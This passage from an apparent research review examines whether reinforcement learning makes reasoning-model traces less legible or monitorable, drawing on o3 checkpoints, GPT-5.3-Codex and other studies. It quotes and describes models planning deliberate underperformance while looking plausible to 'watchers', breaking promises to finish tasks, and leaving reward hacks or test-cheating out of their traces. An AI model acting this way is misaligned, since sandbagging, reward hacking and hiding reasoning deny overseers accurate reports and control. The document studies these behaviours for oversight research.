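They measured legibility with the answer-guessing test described earlier, in which three small models read partial traces. At each of ten cut-off points, they took the readers' success rate on the reinforcement learning model's traces and subtracted the readers' success rate on the supervised model's traces. The legibility figures in the table are the areas under the resulting curves, and a negative number means the reinforcement learning traces were harder to follow.

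| Result | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other seeds, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
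| Legibility to other seeds, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The accuracies before training add together correct first answers and correct last answers, because the untrained models often answered the given question and then wrote new ones.

For Llama and Gemma, the readers did worse on the reinforcement learning traces than on the supervised ones. The gap didn't shrink when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy, so the supervised models' higher accuracy in mathematics doesn't explain it. For Qwen, the readers did almost equally well on both.

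Sullivan and Koller don't give a unit for these areas, so −0.24 shouldn't be read as 24 percentage points. That reading would imply an average difference of 56 points for Qwen in the test with other seeds, which is implausible because readers can guess little from the first half of a trace. If the areas are sums over the ten cut-off points, the readers' success rate was about 2.4 percentage points lower on average for Llama, and the gap was probably larger towards the end of the traces.

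The models relied on their traces. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a trace with one of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell by around 60 percentage points in the Llama reinforcement learning runs, 40 in the Gemma runs and 90 in the Qwen runs. The lower legibility of the Llama and Gemma traces therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that the models had stopped using them.

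### Whether reinforcement learning made the traces less clear

Sullivan and Koller scored only trained models, so the comparison has no baseline from before training. Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K teaches a model to imitate short, orderly solutions. The same negative gap would appear if fine-tuning made the traces clearer and reinforcement learning left them unchanged. The experiment shows which method produced more legible traces, but not whether reinforcement learning reduced legibility.

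*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) compared traces from two small models before and after GRPO training on medical calculations. Five other models read the traces, with any explicit statement of the answer removed, and pairs of these models agreed on an answer more often after the training. Agreement rose from 25% to 46% for traces from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 11% to 39% for traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

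Readers can agree without understanding a trace, since a misleading one can guide them all to the same wrong answer. With the DeepSeek model's traces, the readers' own accuracy stayed at about 30%. Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers to rate traces from four model configurations, and the configurations that produced more agreement between models tended to get better ratings for clarity. Four configurations are too few to establish the link. The result is still compatible with Sullivan and Koller's, because reinforcement learning could make traces clearer than before but less clear than supervised fine-tuning would.

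The example traces in Sullivan and Koller's appendix, which they describe as anecdotal, are all in plain English. In one, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning works out two fewer than 25 by writing "2 - 25 = 23". In another, the Gemma model trained the same way writes that Lily, who has 50 friends, has "50 + 50 = 100 friends", but still reaches the right total for Lily and Amy together. These lines could mislead a reader, but they are easy to read. Supervised traces can be just as confusing. On a problem about a traffic jam, the supervised Gemma model writes that 10 minus 15 is 5, while the reinforcement learning version subtracts correctly.

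The reader models in this test have between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so they may struggle with text that a person or a larger monitor would find easy. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, whose method the test partly follows, provides fairly reassuring evidence about this. It ranked 12 reasoning models by how well weaker models could finish a problem from part of a trace. Rankings from two different weak readers had a correlation of 0.90, and the rankings stayed similar when the researchers excluded partial traces that already contained the correct answer. But the 12 models differed greatly from one another, and a stable ranking doesn't guarantee that such readers can measure a small gap between two versions of the same model.

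Sullivan and Koller also had models from different seeds read each other's traces. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at this than their supervised counterparts, which Sullivan and Koller interpret as each run drifting in its own direction. If so, a model trained on the same data from a different seed could be a poor monitor. However, the five supervised models had all learned to imitate the same written solutions, so it isn't surprising that they could follow one another's traces. Reinforcement learning would also produce this result if it made traces less clear to every reader. Having each model read its own traces would help separate the two explanations, because a model whose traces had drifted in their own direction should find them easier to read than other models do.

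### New behaviour or sharper existing behaviour

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how new the task was to each. In *behaviour sharpening*, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. New behaviour is a way of solving problems that can't be drawn out of the starting model. They hypothesize that language drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, since nothing in the reward stops new wording from developing along with it. When sharpening is enough, they expect little drift, because *RL's Razor* suggests that training tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Goal-based rewards can produce new language, as shown by older experiments in which groups of agents invented their own codes while learning to communicate.

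The results for all three models fit the hypothesis. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer. Its traces were as legible after reinforcement learning as after supervised fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at the start, and their traces were less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. But Qwen is the only example of sharpening, and it also differs from the other two in size and pretraining data.

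A large gain in accuracy is also weak evidence of new behaviour. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of solving a problem falls exponentially with the number of steps, so small improvements in each step can have a large combined effect. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 60% of the time, it solves the problem about 8% of the time. At 75% per step, it succeeds about 24% of the time. This increase is almost exactly the same as Llama's and requires no new behaviour.

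A better way to check for new behaviour is to give the starting model many attempts at each problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) applies this test to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained by reinforcement learning from models that already wrote reasoning traces. Yang looked for problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, despite completing every attempt. The trained models' success on these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any of four test sets, after allowing for problems that only the starting model solved. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or answering correctly more consistently. In a separate run on an 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning halved the number of backtracking words such as "wait".

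If Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis is right, these 20 models should therefore show little drift. Anyone could test this by scoring their traces against those of the public models they started from. This would extend the evidence to models with well over 1.5 billion parameters.

Longer training can narrow the set of solutions a model produces without making it much more accurate. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its single-attempt accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model concentrating on fewer of its correct solutions. They also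 found that some problems became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable.

If people also use the solutions that the model abandoned, this sharpening increases drift under Sullivan and Koller's definition. The definition therefore fits poorly with their hypothesis, which predicts little drift from sharpening. The hypothesis makes more sense if it concerns strange wording, which their readers were meant to detect. Even then, sharpening can make traces useless to their intended readers. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, models abandoned Ukrainian or Chinese largely because they could already reason in English.

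Reinforcement learning may produce new behaviour only under certain conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that it expanded the range of problems a model could solve within 128 attempts only if the training tasks were difficult but not beyond the model's ability. Evidence from models' internals is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and active by the end. However, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

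In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the clearest view of how new behaviour affects a trace. They trained a small model to shorten strings of letters using fixed rules, so they could check every step by machine. On harder problems, writing out each step would exceed the 256-token limit. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format.

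At first, reinforcement learning made the model better at applying single rules. From about iteration 5,000, the model began to combine several rules in one step, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" without writing "bc" in between. By about iteration 12,500, these combined steps were more common than single-rule steps. A reader who knows the rules can still check a combined step, but has to work out what the model skipped.

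New abilities could plausibly make traces harder to read in this way, although the token limit created much of the pressure to skip steps. The comparison with supervised training also differed from Sullivan and Koller's. Abdulsalam and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on its own correct solutions, and that copy wrote far more invalid steps than the GRPO-trained copy. Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate everything in a successful trace, including its mistakes, while GRPO also discouraged steps common in failed attempts. Supervised training may therefore protect readability only when the examples are clear, as they were in GSM8K.

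Combined steps appeared only after a delay, which is a reason for caution about short runs. Sullivan and Koller compared selected checkpoints from runs of one or two passes and didn't plot legibility against training steps, so their results can't show whether the gap was growing, had levelled off or was starting to shrink. Traces were also limited to 256 tokens, which left the models little room to develop shorthand that might appear in much longer reasoning.

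## Vocabulary change across the training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3

Sullivan and Koller's models were small and wrote at most 256 tokens per response. The main published evidence on wording from a frontier-scale training run comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI hides o3's full traces from the public, but it let Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, read them for about six months. OpenAI also gave Apollo checkpoints from capability-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

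The two organizations first described these checkpoints in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study led by Bronson Schoen that is mainly about training models not to deceive. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the changes in the traces more closely. Together, the two publications describe words that were rare in early traces, familiar words that took on new meanings, and loops in which the model repeats the same few words.

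### What is known about the run

Accounts differ on how the run relates to the released o3. Apollo Research called it experimental in 2025. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said that OpenAI didn't intend to deploy the model and that it was different from o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who works at OpenAI, later wrote that the run was a portion of o3's training. Their account is more recent and comes partly from inside the company, so it is probably more reliable. If the run was only a portion, o3 may have had further capability training after the last checkpoint, which complicates any comparison between that checkpoint and the released model.

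These accounts label the checkpoints only as earlier or later in training. None gives the number of steps, traces or chip hours between them, and none scores the traces for readability. The accounts therefore show whether the vocabulary changed during training, but not how much training the change took or how much harder the text became to read.

### Words that early traces hardly used

The 2025 study's appendix on unusual terminology measures how overused words are relative to general web text. According to OpenAI, the web figures come from a 2017 dataset, and the aim is to find extreme outliers.

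*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports from the study that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's traces as in ordinary text when the model answered science questions. It was 6,943 times as common on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. "Overshadow" was roughly 60,000 times as common as in web text.

These ratios don't measure how often the words appear in the traces. If "marinade" makes up one in every million words on the web, 8,344 times that is about one word in 120, so it would appear in almost every paragraph. If it makes up one in ten million, the rate in the traces is about one word in 1,200. General web text is also a crude baseline for science questions, since any chemistry solution will use chemistry terms more often than the web does, though that doesn't explain "marinade".

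A high ratio in the finished model also doesn't show when the word spread. To track this, the appendix compares checkpoints, and reports that unusual terminology increased during capability training. Schoen later repeated the analysis for "autop", which o3 uses for various things related to automated testing. Like the other terms in the appendix, its frequency started near zero and rose significantly, though Schoen did not give exact rates.

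A word like "autop" can also mislead a careful reader. One reader assumed that "OpenAI autop grader" was the name of real software and asked how o3 had learned about it. Schoen thought o3 was more likely using "autop" as loose shorthand, perhaps from AutoPrompt, a published method for generating prompts. In one trace, "autop-run" seems to mean something like a test harness, the software that runs a model's code and checks the results.

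Because many of the odd words sound deceptive, some people suspected that Apollo's experiments had produced them. Hobbhahn rejects this because the ordinary o3 already used the words before Apollo and OpenAI gave it any anti-deception training. The higher rate of "marinade" on science questions also suggests that the word has little to do with deception.

Hobbhahn guesses that the words result from a lot of reinforcement learning, probably with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for long traces. A length penalty would also help explain why o3's sentences often leave out connecting words. If OpenAI used one, the reward depended on more than the outcome, and the penalty may have caused some of the change in style. But a length penalty doesn't explain "marinade" well, because a word that adds nothing makes a trace longer.

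### Familiar words with new meanings

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone outside the task's scenario might grade or oversee it. o3 sometimes called such graders and overseers "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". They found that these terms were rare early in capability training. Later checkpoints used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

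1a3orn gives an example from o3 in which the model plans to produce bad predictions on purpose and adds, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." The sentence is grammatical, and most readers would guess roughly who the watchers are. The meaning of "aggregator" is harder to guess. A reader who takes it to mean a program that combines data could follow every sentence and still miss that the model is thinking about its grade.

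Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. Frequency counts work well for finding "overshadow", which rarely belongs in a solution to a science problem. But "scoreboard" might have an ordinary meaning, especially in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal that was one of their five tests. There it could mean the game's score or the hidden grading of the model. Readers can tell which only from the surrounding text, and sometimes that is unclear too.

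The published chart isn't conclusive evidence that the words changed meaning, because the model could just be discussing its grader more often. If an early checkpoint did so in 2 traces out of 100 and a late one in 40, even an ordinary word such as "reward" would refer to the model's own grading more often. The chart includes "reward" and shows the same pattern for it. A stricter test would measure the share of all references to a grader that use "aggregator" or "watchers" instead of a plain word like "grader". If that share rose, a reader who knew only the plain words would miss more of the discussion.

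The share of samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one. On capability tests, this share stayed at zero, but the broader category of metagaming rose there too. As with the Olmo checkpoints, these figures measure a change in content, not readability.

The increase in metagaming isn't simply a result of the model mentioning graders more because it writes more about everything. In a test called Log Falsification, the model has to record treatment plant readings that exceed a required limit, and it is under pressure to falsify them. The share of traces with metagaming rose steadily over capability training, while the number of reasoning tokens per sample stayed roughly constant. This doesn't show that readability fell at constant length, because the chart counts traces with metagaming and doesn't measure how readable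 they are.

Other words also seem to have widened in meaning. Across the same five tests, the model used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, and METR had noted that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly named it as the source of an evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that the model seems to use the name for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. The late o3 checkpoint also used "Myself" as a subject, as in "Myself want to pass". Schoen thinks this often refers to the model as the writer of the private trace, as distinct from ChatGPT, which writes the public answer. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who has studied o3's traces at length, finds most uses interchangeable with "I" or "we". If two experienced readers disagree about what "Myself" refers to, a monitor will probably have trouble interpreting it too.

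At least some of the mentions of graders reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of checkpoints from the same o3 run on invented documents about what graders reward. They then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% when they said that graders reward honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A reader who doesn't understand "watchers" or "aggregator" could therefore miss reasoning that affects what the model does next.

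### Loops and later safety training

Some published examples from o3 contain loops, in which the model repeats words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "vantage" many times with no apparent purpose. nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of the odd words it often uses and asked it to work out what they meant. The model approached them as a puzzle, trying word lengths, initials and synonyms, and then wrote the same 14-word phrase fourteen times in a row without remarking that it was using the words it had been asked to explain.

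Most of these loops seem to have appeared after the long reinforcement learning that people often blame for them. After OpenAI released a few more traces from before safety training, Schoen reported that terms such as "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common in them, while repetitive loops were far rarer than in the released o3. Schoen attributes the worst loops directly to safety training and was surprised, having understood from OpenAI that it had little effect on readability.

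OpenAI's main safety method at the time was deliberative alignment. In the version used in the anti-deception experiments, according to Hobbhahn, the researchers gave the model a written set of rules and collected its traces and actions. They kept the examples in which it both behaved well and reasoned about the rules, then fine-tuned the model to reproduce them without being shown the rules. This stage therefore trained directly on the text of the traces. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based only on the actions.

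If the selected examples contained odd phrases, fine-tuning would have taught the model to imitate those too. The loops could have spread this way, but nobody has shown that they did. The evidence that safety training caused the spread is Schoen's reading of traces from before and after it. OpenAI has released only a few of the earlier traces, and other training may have taken place in between. Fine-tuning one copy of the late checkpoint on traces and comparing it with an unchanged copy would give much stronger evidence.

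Odd wording was present before safety training, even without the loops. In an excerpt that Schoen shared in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the late checkpoint reasons about whether to fail a test on purpose. It notes that a cunning model and an incompetent one would both get low scores, then writes, "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". It then reasons that a model as capable as ChatGPT would fail only by choice. An outsider can't make sense of the phrase before the colon but can follow the argument without it.

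Safety training also changed how often the traces mentioned graders, in different directions on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming at the late checkpoint | Metagaming in released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Someone who compared an early checkpoint with the released model on Log Falsification alone could easily miss the rise during capability training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the drop on that test means the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them.

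### Why the odd words might have spread

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange traces and describes what we would expect to see if each were at work. The causes can operate together, and the evidence from o3 is relevant to several of them.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Bearing of the o3 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The new wording helps the model think | Removing it lowers accuracy a great deal | Needs a removal test |
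| The words happened to accompany successful reasoning | Removing them costs little or nothing | Needs a removal test |
| Filler helps the model break out of a rut | Odd words come in large blocks | Fits the loops, but not single uses of "watchers" |
| The model is hiding its reasoning | Odd words are more common when someone may be checking | "Marinade" was slightly more common on science questions |
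| Wording drifts at random | Enforcing human language costs no accuracy | DeepSeek's small loss from its language reward counts against this as a full explanation |
| Learned habits clash on unfamiliar questions | Odd words don't increase much over training | Unusual words rose from near zero |

The loops became common only after capability training, which weakens the theory that they were useful filler. If repeating "disclaim" had helped o3 solve hard problems, it should have become common during that training, when o3 was rewarded for solving them. The theory could still hold for shorter bursts of odd words.

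The second cause in the table is the chance reinforcement described at the start, in which rewarding a correct trace raises the probability of everything in it. Jose, who compared 14 reasoning models in 2025, supports a version of this explanation in a comment on 1a3orn's post, but expects that deleting the words would still hurt performance slightly. A model that always writes certain words while reasoning may come to rely on their presence in its context, even if they were useless at first. Removing them would then slightly lower accuracy under either explanation, so the result of such a test could be hard to interpret.

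### Whether o3 is typical

In long public exchanges during 2025 and 2026, Schoen argued with nostalgebraist and 1a3orn about what o3 implies for other models. All three accept that the released o3's traces are unusually bad and that its long loops probably do no useful work. They disagree about what happens when developers train on outcomes without taking particular steps to keep the traces readable.

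Schoen expects word meanings to drift under those conditions, much as people's private notes become hard for others to read because only the writer needs to understand them. The claim is fairly modest, because it doesn't involve an alien language or endless loops, and Schoen thinks easy remedies probably exist.

The best evidence for this view is the o3 run itself, where the vocabulary changed before safety training could have affected it. DeepSeek also found R1-Zero's traces hard to read, which provides some support from another company. Schoen also points to Meta's report on its Code World Model, a language model for programming. Gibberish became rarer at the start of that model's reinforcement learning because it usually lowered the reward. According to the report, it can later increase "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on software engineering tasks.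 Readability would then rise before falling, and a study that stopped early would report an improvement.

nostalgebraist believes that o3 is an outlier and that readability depends on the details of a model's training and starting point. The main evidence is that many other reasoning models, from DeepSeek, Google, xAI, Alibaba and others, write something much closer to ordinary English. Some of them are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If drift like o3's were the default, nostalgebraist would expect some other developer to have ended up with it by using a simple recipe and not worrying about readability. Even R1-Zero, which came from roughly that kind of recipe, seems to nostalgebraist much easier to read than o3.

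Jose's comparison had seemed to contradict this because it found highly unreadable traces from R1. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran that part of the experiment with the same code and the same 100 science questions, but a different hosting company. A judge model rated the traces, giving higher scores to less readable text. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported 29.4% above 7. The new host's copy of R1 also answered more questions correctly, which suggests a faulty setup at the original host had produced the gibberish. Jose found this "pretty convincing" and accepted that the original paper didn't support some of its claims, but thought Schoen's argument held up well without it.

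The rerun removes one piece of evidence for widespread unreadability, but it doesn't show how outcome rewards affect readability by default. R1 was trained with the cold-start data and the language reward, so Schoen can reply that its developers had already addressed the problem. Schoen makes a similar argument about other readable models, including Anthropic's, saying that their developers may have put training pressure on the traces.

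nostalgebraist objects that this reply makes the theory impossible to test. Unreadable traces count in its favour, and readable ones count for nothing because the developer might have intervened in secret. The objection is strong, especially as the one intervention on o3 that outsiders know something about seems to have made its traces worse. We can't assume that unseen training on traces would have made other models clearer.

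1a3orn argues that o3 and later OpenAI models such as GPT-5 should count as one case of odd vocabulary, because the later models probably learned in part from o3's traces or share its origins. 1a3orn also thinks a term like "watchers" is ordinary jargon, well short of a new language. Schoen answers that nobody is predicting a new language and that jargon can still defeat a monitor.

1a3orn has also read hundreds of traces from open-weight models, particularly DeepSeek V3.2, and concludes that their terse style imitates human shorthand. In a puzzle about animals, V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", though each abbreviation takes two tokens and the full word takes one. When 1a3orn wrote out the words in a 92-token passage, it shrank to 89 tokens. A code that training had shaped for efficiency should save tokens, so this looks more like a habit copied from people's notes. This is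 good evidence about where the abbreviations came from, but DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a language reward and a length penalty, so its traces can't show what happens without them. Shorthand can also be hard to read even if it was copied from people.

The evidence on o3 itself favours Schoen, because the model's vocabulary changed during capability training and safety training can explain only the loops. But nostalgebraist's comparison with other models is persuasive on the severity of the drift. R1-Zero and the Code World Model suggest that some loss of readability is common in outcome-based training, but o3 is still the only case that shows ordinary English words taking on new meanings over successive checkpoints.

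### Evidence that could change minds

Schoen says there is no empirical evidence that word meanings stay stable under outcome-based training when developers take no special measures. A long run with a fully published recipe, no training on traces and a stable vocabulary would be such evidence. nostalgebraist wants to know which developers trained on their models' traces and how. If most did and o3's capability run did not, the readable models would no longer be evidence that o3 is an outlier. 1a3orn asks for cases from outside o3's family.

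Researchers could help test all three positions by repeating the word counts from the 2025 appendix on the checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo RL-Zero models, which started reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on readable traces. They would first need to check how much reasoning text the base model saw in earlier training, since 1a3orn expects that to set the style of the traces.

The sample needn't be huge. At 5,000 words per trace, 800 traces per checkpoint would provide 4 million words to search. A word that started at one use per million would appear about four times at first and about 40 times after a tenfold rise. Among thousands of rare words, some would become more frequent by chance, so the researchers should confirm each rise on a new set of questions. They would also have to read many of the traces themselves to find a word like "aggregator", which looks normal until someone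 asks what it refers to.

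## Comparing model sizes, model generations and reinforcement learning budgets

The o3 run is unusual because outsiders have seen results from several of its checkpoints. For most frontier models, outsiders have results only from the released version, so they compare one release with the next. If each generation received more reinforcement learning than the last, a steady loss of readability across releases would look like a dose-response curve.

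However, companies rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning a model received, so such a curve has no numbers on its horizontal axis. Suppose a model scores 90 for readability and its successor scores 80 on the same questions, with the same judge. The successor is harder to read, which matters to anyone who has to monitor it. But it may also be larger, have different pretraining data, and have been trained with a new length penalty. With only three or four generations to compare, any two quantities that rise with each release will put the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the comparison which change made the text worse.

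Some differences between model generations become public only later. For example, OpenAI's accidental grading of traces affected GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. Before the company disclosed this, anyone comparing the two could have mistaken an effect of the grading for an effect of longer training.

Model generations aren't independent of each other either. If a company fine-tunes a new model on its predecessor's traces, as 1a3orn suspects OpenAI did with o3's traces, a pattern that reinforcement learning produced once could appear in every later model.

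Even when developers publish the full training recipe, the amount of training can be hard to express as one number. Some open-weight developers train separate expert models for reasoning, chat and agent tasks, then distil them by training a single model to imitate all three. The released model may have had little reinforcement learning of its own, but its traces are still affected by the three experts' training runs.

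### Non-English words in GPT-5.3-Codex

Language mixing rose sharply between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a GPT-5.2 model labelled Robin Alpha. That is about 55 tokens in every 10,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two for each of the others.

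Apollo also reported that the foreign words often made sense in context, replacing English words in otherwise English sentences. How much this hurts readability depends on the word. Take two invented examples. In "the loop fails because the list is 空 at the start", a reader can fairly easily guess that 空 means "empty". In "We should 不 delete the log file", 不 means "not", so a reader who skips it will understand the opposite of what the model wrote.

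Non-Latin words were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so the average may describe very few traces well. If 2% of all reasoning tokens belonged to loops and a quarter of those were non-Latin, the loops would contribute 0.5 percentage points, and the share everywhere else would be about 0.05%. That is still three times GPT-5's figure, but a reader would rarely notice non-Latin words outside the loops.

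The three figures are weak evidence of a trend across generations. Readability held steady from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and then dropped with GPT-5.3-Codex, but that last model is specialized for programming, while Apollo's other two figures are for general models. A figure for GPT-5.2-Codex would have helped separate the effect of the newer generation from the effect of training for code. Apollo compared the two Codex models on their ability to sabotage machine learning work, but the system card gives no matching comparison of their language.

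The low figure for GPT-5 doesn't mean that its traces were easy to read, either, since the "Ear illusions" fragment would score zero. The figures show only that non-Latin tokens became far more common in this one later model, not whether its English also got stranger or whether more reinforcement learning was responsible.

### Monitorability from one release to the next

Developers publish more about monitorability than about readability, and the recent results are mostly bad. OpenAI published its reassuring study in December 2025, but within a year it reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

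One of OpenAI's measures is the share of a model's misbehaviour that a monitor catches from the inputs and the trace alone. Astra scores lower on this measure, which OpenAI describes as a fall in how much incriminating information the trace contains. That fall concerns what the model leaves out, so it doesn't measure readability. OpenAI attributes the decline to the model's greater intelligence, and doesn't believe that changes to the architecture or direct training pressure on the traces caused it. If OpenAI is right, better pretraining could have much the same effect as more reinforcement learning.

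The UK AI Security Institute sees a similar decline in its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated. This is independent evidence about monitorability, but it doesn't measure how readable the traces are or isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning budget.

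A trace can stay readable while revealing less to a monitor, as an invented example shows. A model has to repair a function that reads dates, and three tests are failing. An early version of the model writes: "The real bug is in the time zones, which would take a while to fix. The tests only use three dates, so I could just return the right answers for those." A later version makes the same choice but writes only: "Three tests fail. I'll add handling for these dates and run the tests again." Both traces are easy to follow and would get a 4 on Google DeepMind's scale, so a readability curve through these two points would be flat, even though the later trace leaves out the decision to cheat that a monitor could see in the first.

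*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) produced faults like this on purpose. The researchers fine-tuned some models to rationalize answers after the fact, others to internalize their reasoning so that less of it appeared in the trace, and a third group to encode their reasoning. Warning signs emerged at different rates for different faults, and the researchers recommend checking traces throughout training instead of at a single checkpoint. A comparison between two finished models could easily reveal one fault and miss another.

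In a small experimental run, Google measured what happened when training put pressure on the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of reward hacking, where a model earns its score without doing the task properly, rose by a relative 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. So, at least in this small experiment, the traces became less informative because of that pressure.

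### Reasoning without a trace

A model can leave more out of its trace if it needs the trace less. Researchers test how well a model does without a trace by requiring an immediate answer. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. It estimates how long a typical person would take on tasks that each model gets right half the time under this condition. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

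Seven doublings multiply the time by 128, so the same trend implies about 1.4 seconds for GPT-2. Much of the rise came before companies trained reasoning models with large-scale outcome-based reinforcement learning, since OpenAI released o1 only in late 2024. Because this ability was already rising, its growth alongside reinforcement learning budgets since o1 is much less convincing evidence that the larger budgets caused it.

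Pretraining is a better candidate. In its study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI found that models reason better without a trace when their base model has lower perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a trace. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and performance without a trace in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and asks every frontier developer to publish both measurements.

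These results don't measure readability, and reasoning without a trace could increase even as the decline in readability shrinks. Sullivan and Koller expect little language drift when a model can already do most of what its training rewards. A better base model starts with more of those abilities, so its wording might change less during reinforcement learning. Its traces would then stay clear while it did more of its reasoning outside them. This is speculative, since Sullivan and Koller had only one capable starting model, but it is a good reason not to use a rise in reasoning without a trace as a stand-in for falling readability.

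### Two results on controlling the trace

The most direct data on reinforcement learning are about controllability, which is how well a model can alter its reasoning on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tests this with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to reason in lowercase or avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

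All 13 reasoning models scored poorly, with the frontier models ranging from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. OpenAI considers the low scores reassuring, because a model that can't write in lowercase on request may also struggle to hide a plan from a monitor.

The effect of reinforcement learning appears to differ across OpenAI's publications. The table also includes figures from the company's system card for Astra.

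| What changed | Controllability | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models in two open-weight families | Rose, with less effect at larger sizes | March 2026 |
| More time to reason | Fell | March 2026 |
| More reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero Math | Fell more than tenfold | March 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning and model-generated data | Can rise | November 2026 |
| From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | Rose from 16.1% to 60.9% | Astra system card |

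The March result is about what happened in a particular Olmo run, and the November result is about what reinforcement learning can do, so they conflict only if the Olmo result is taken as a general rule. The March announcement encourages that reading by stating that controllability falls as models undergo more post-training.

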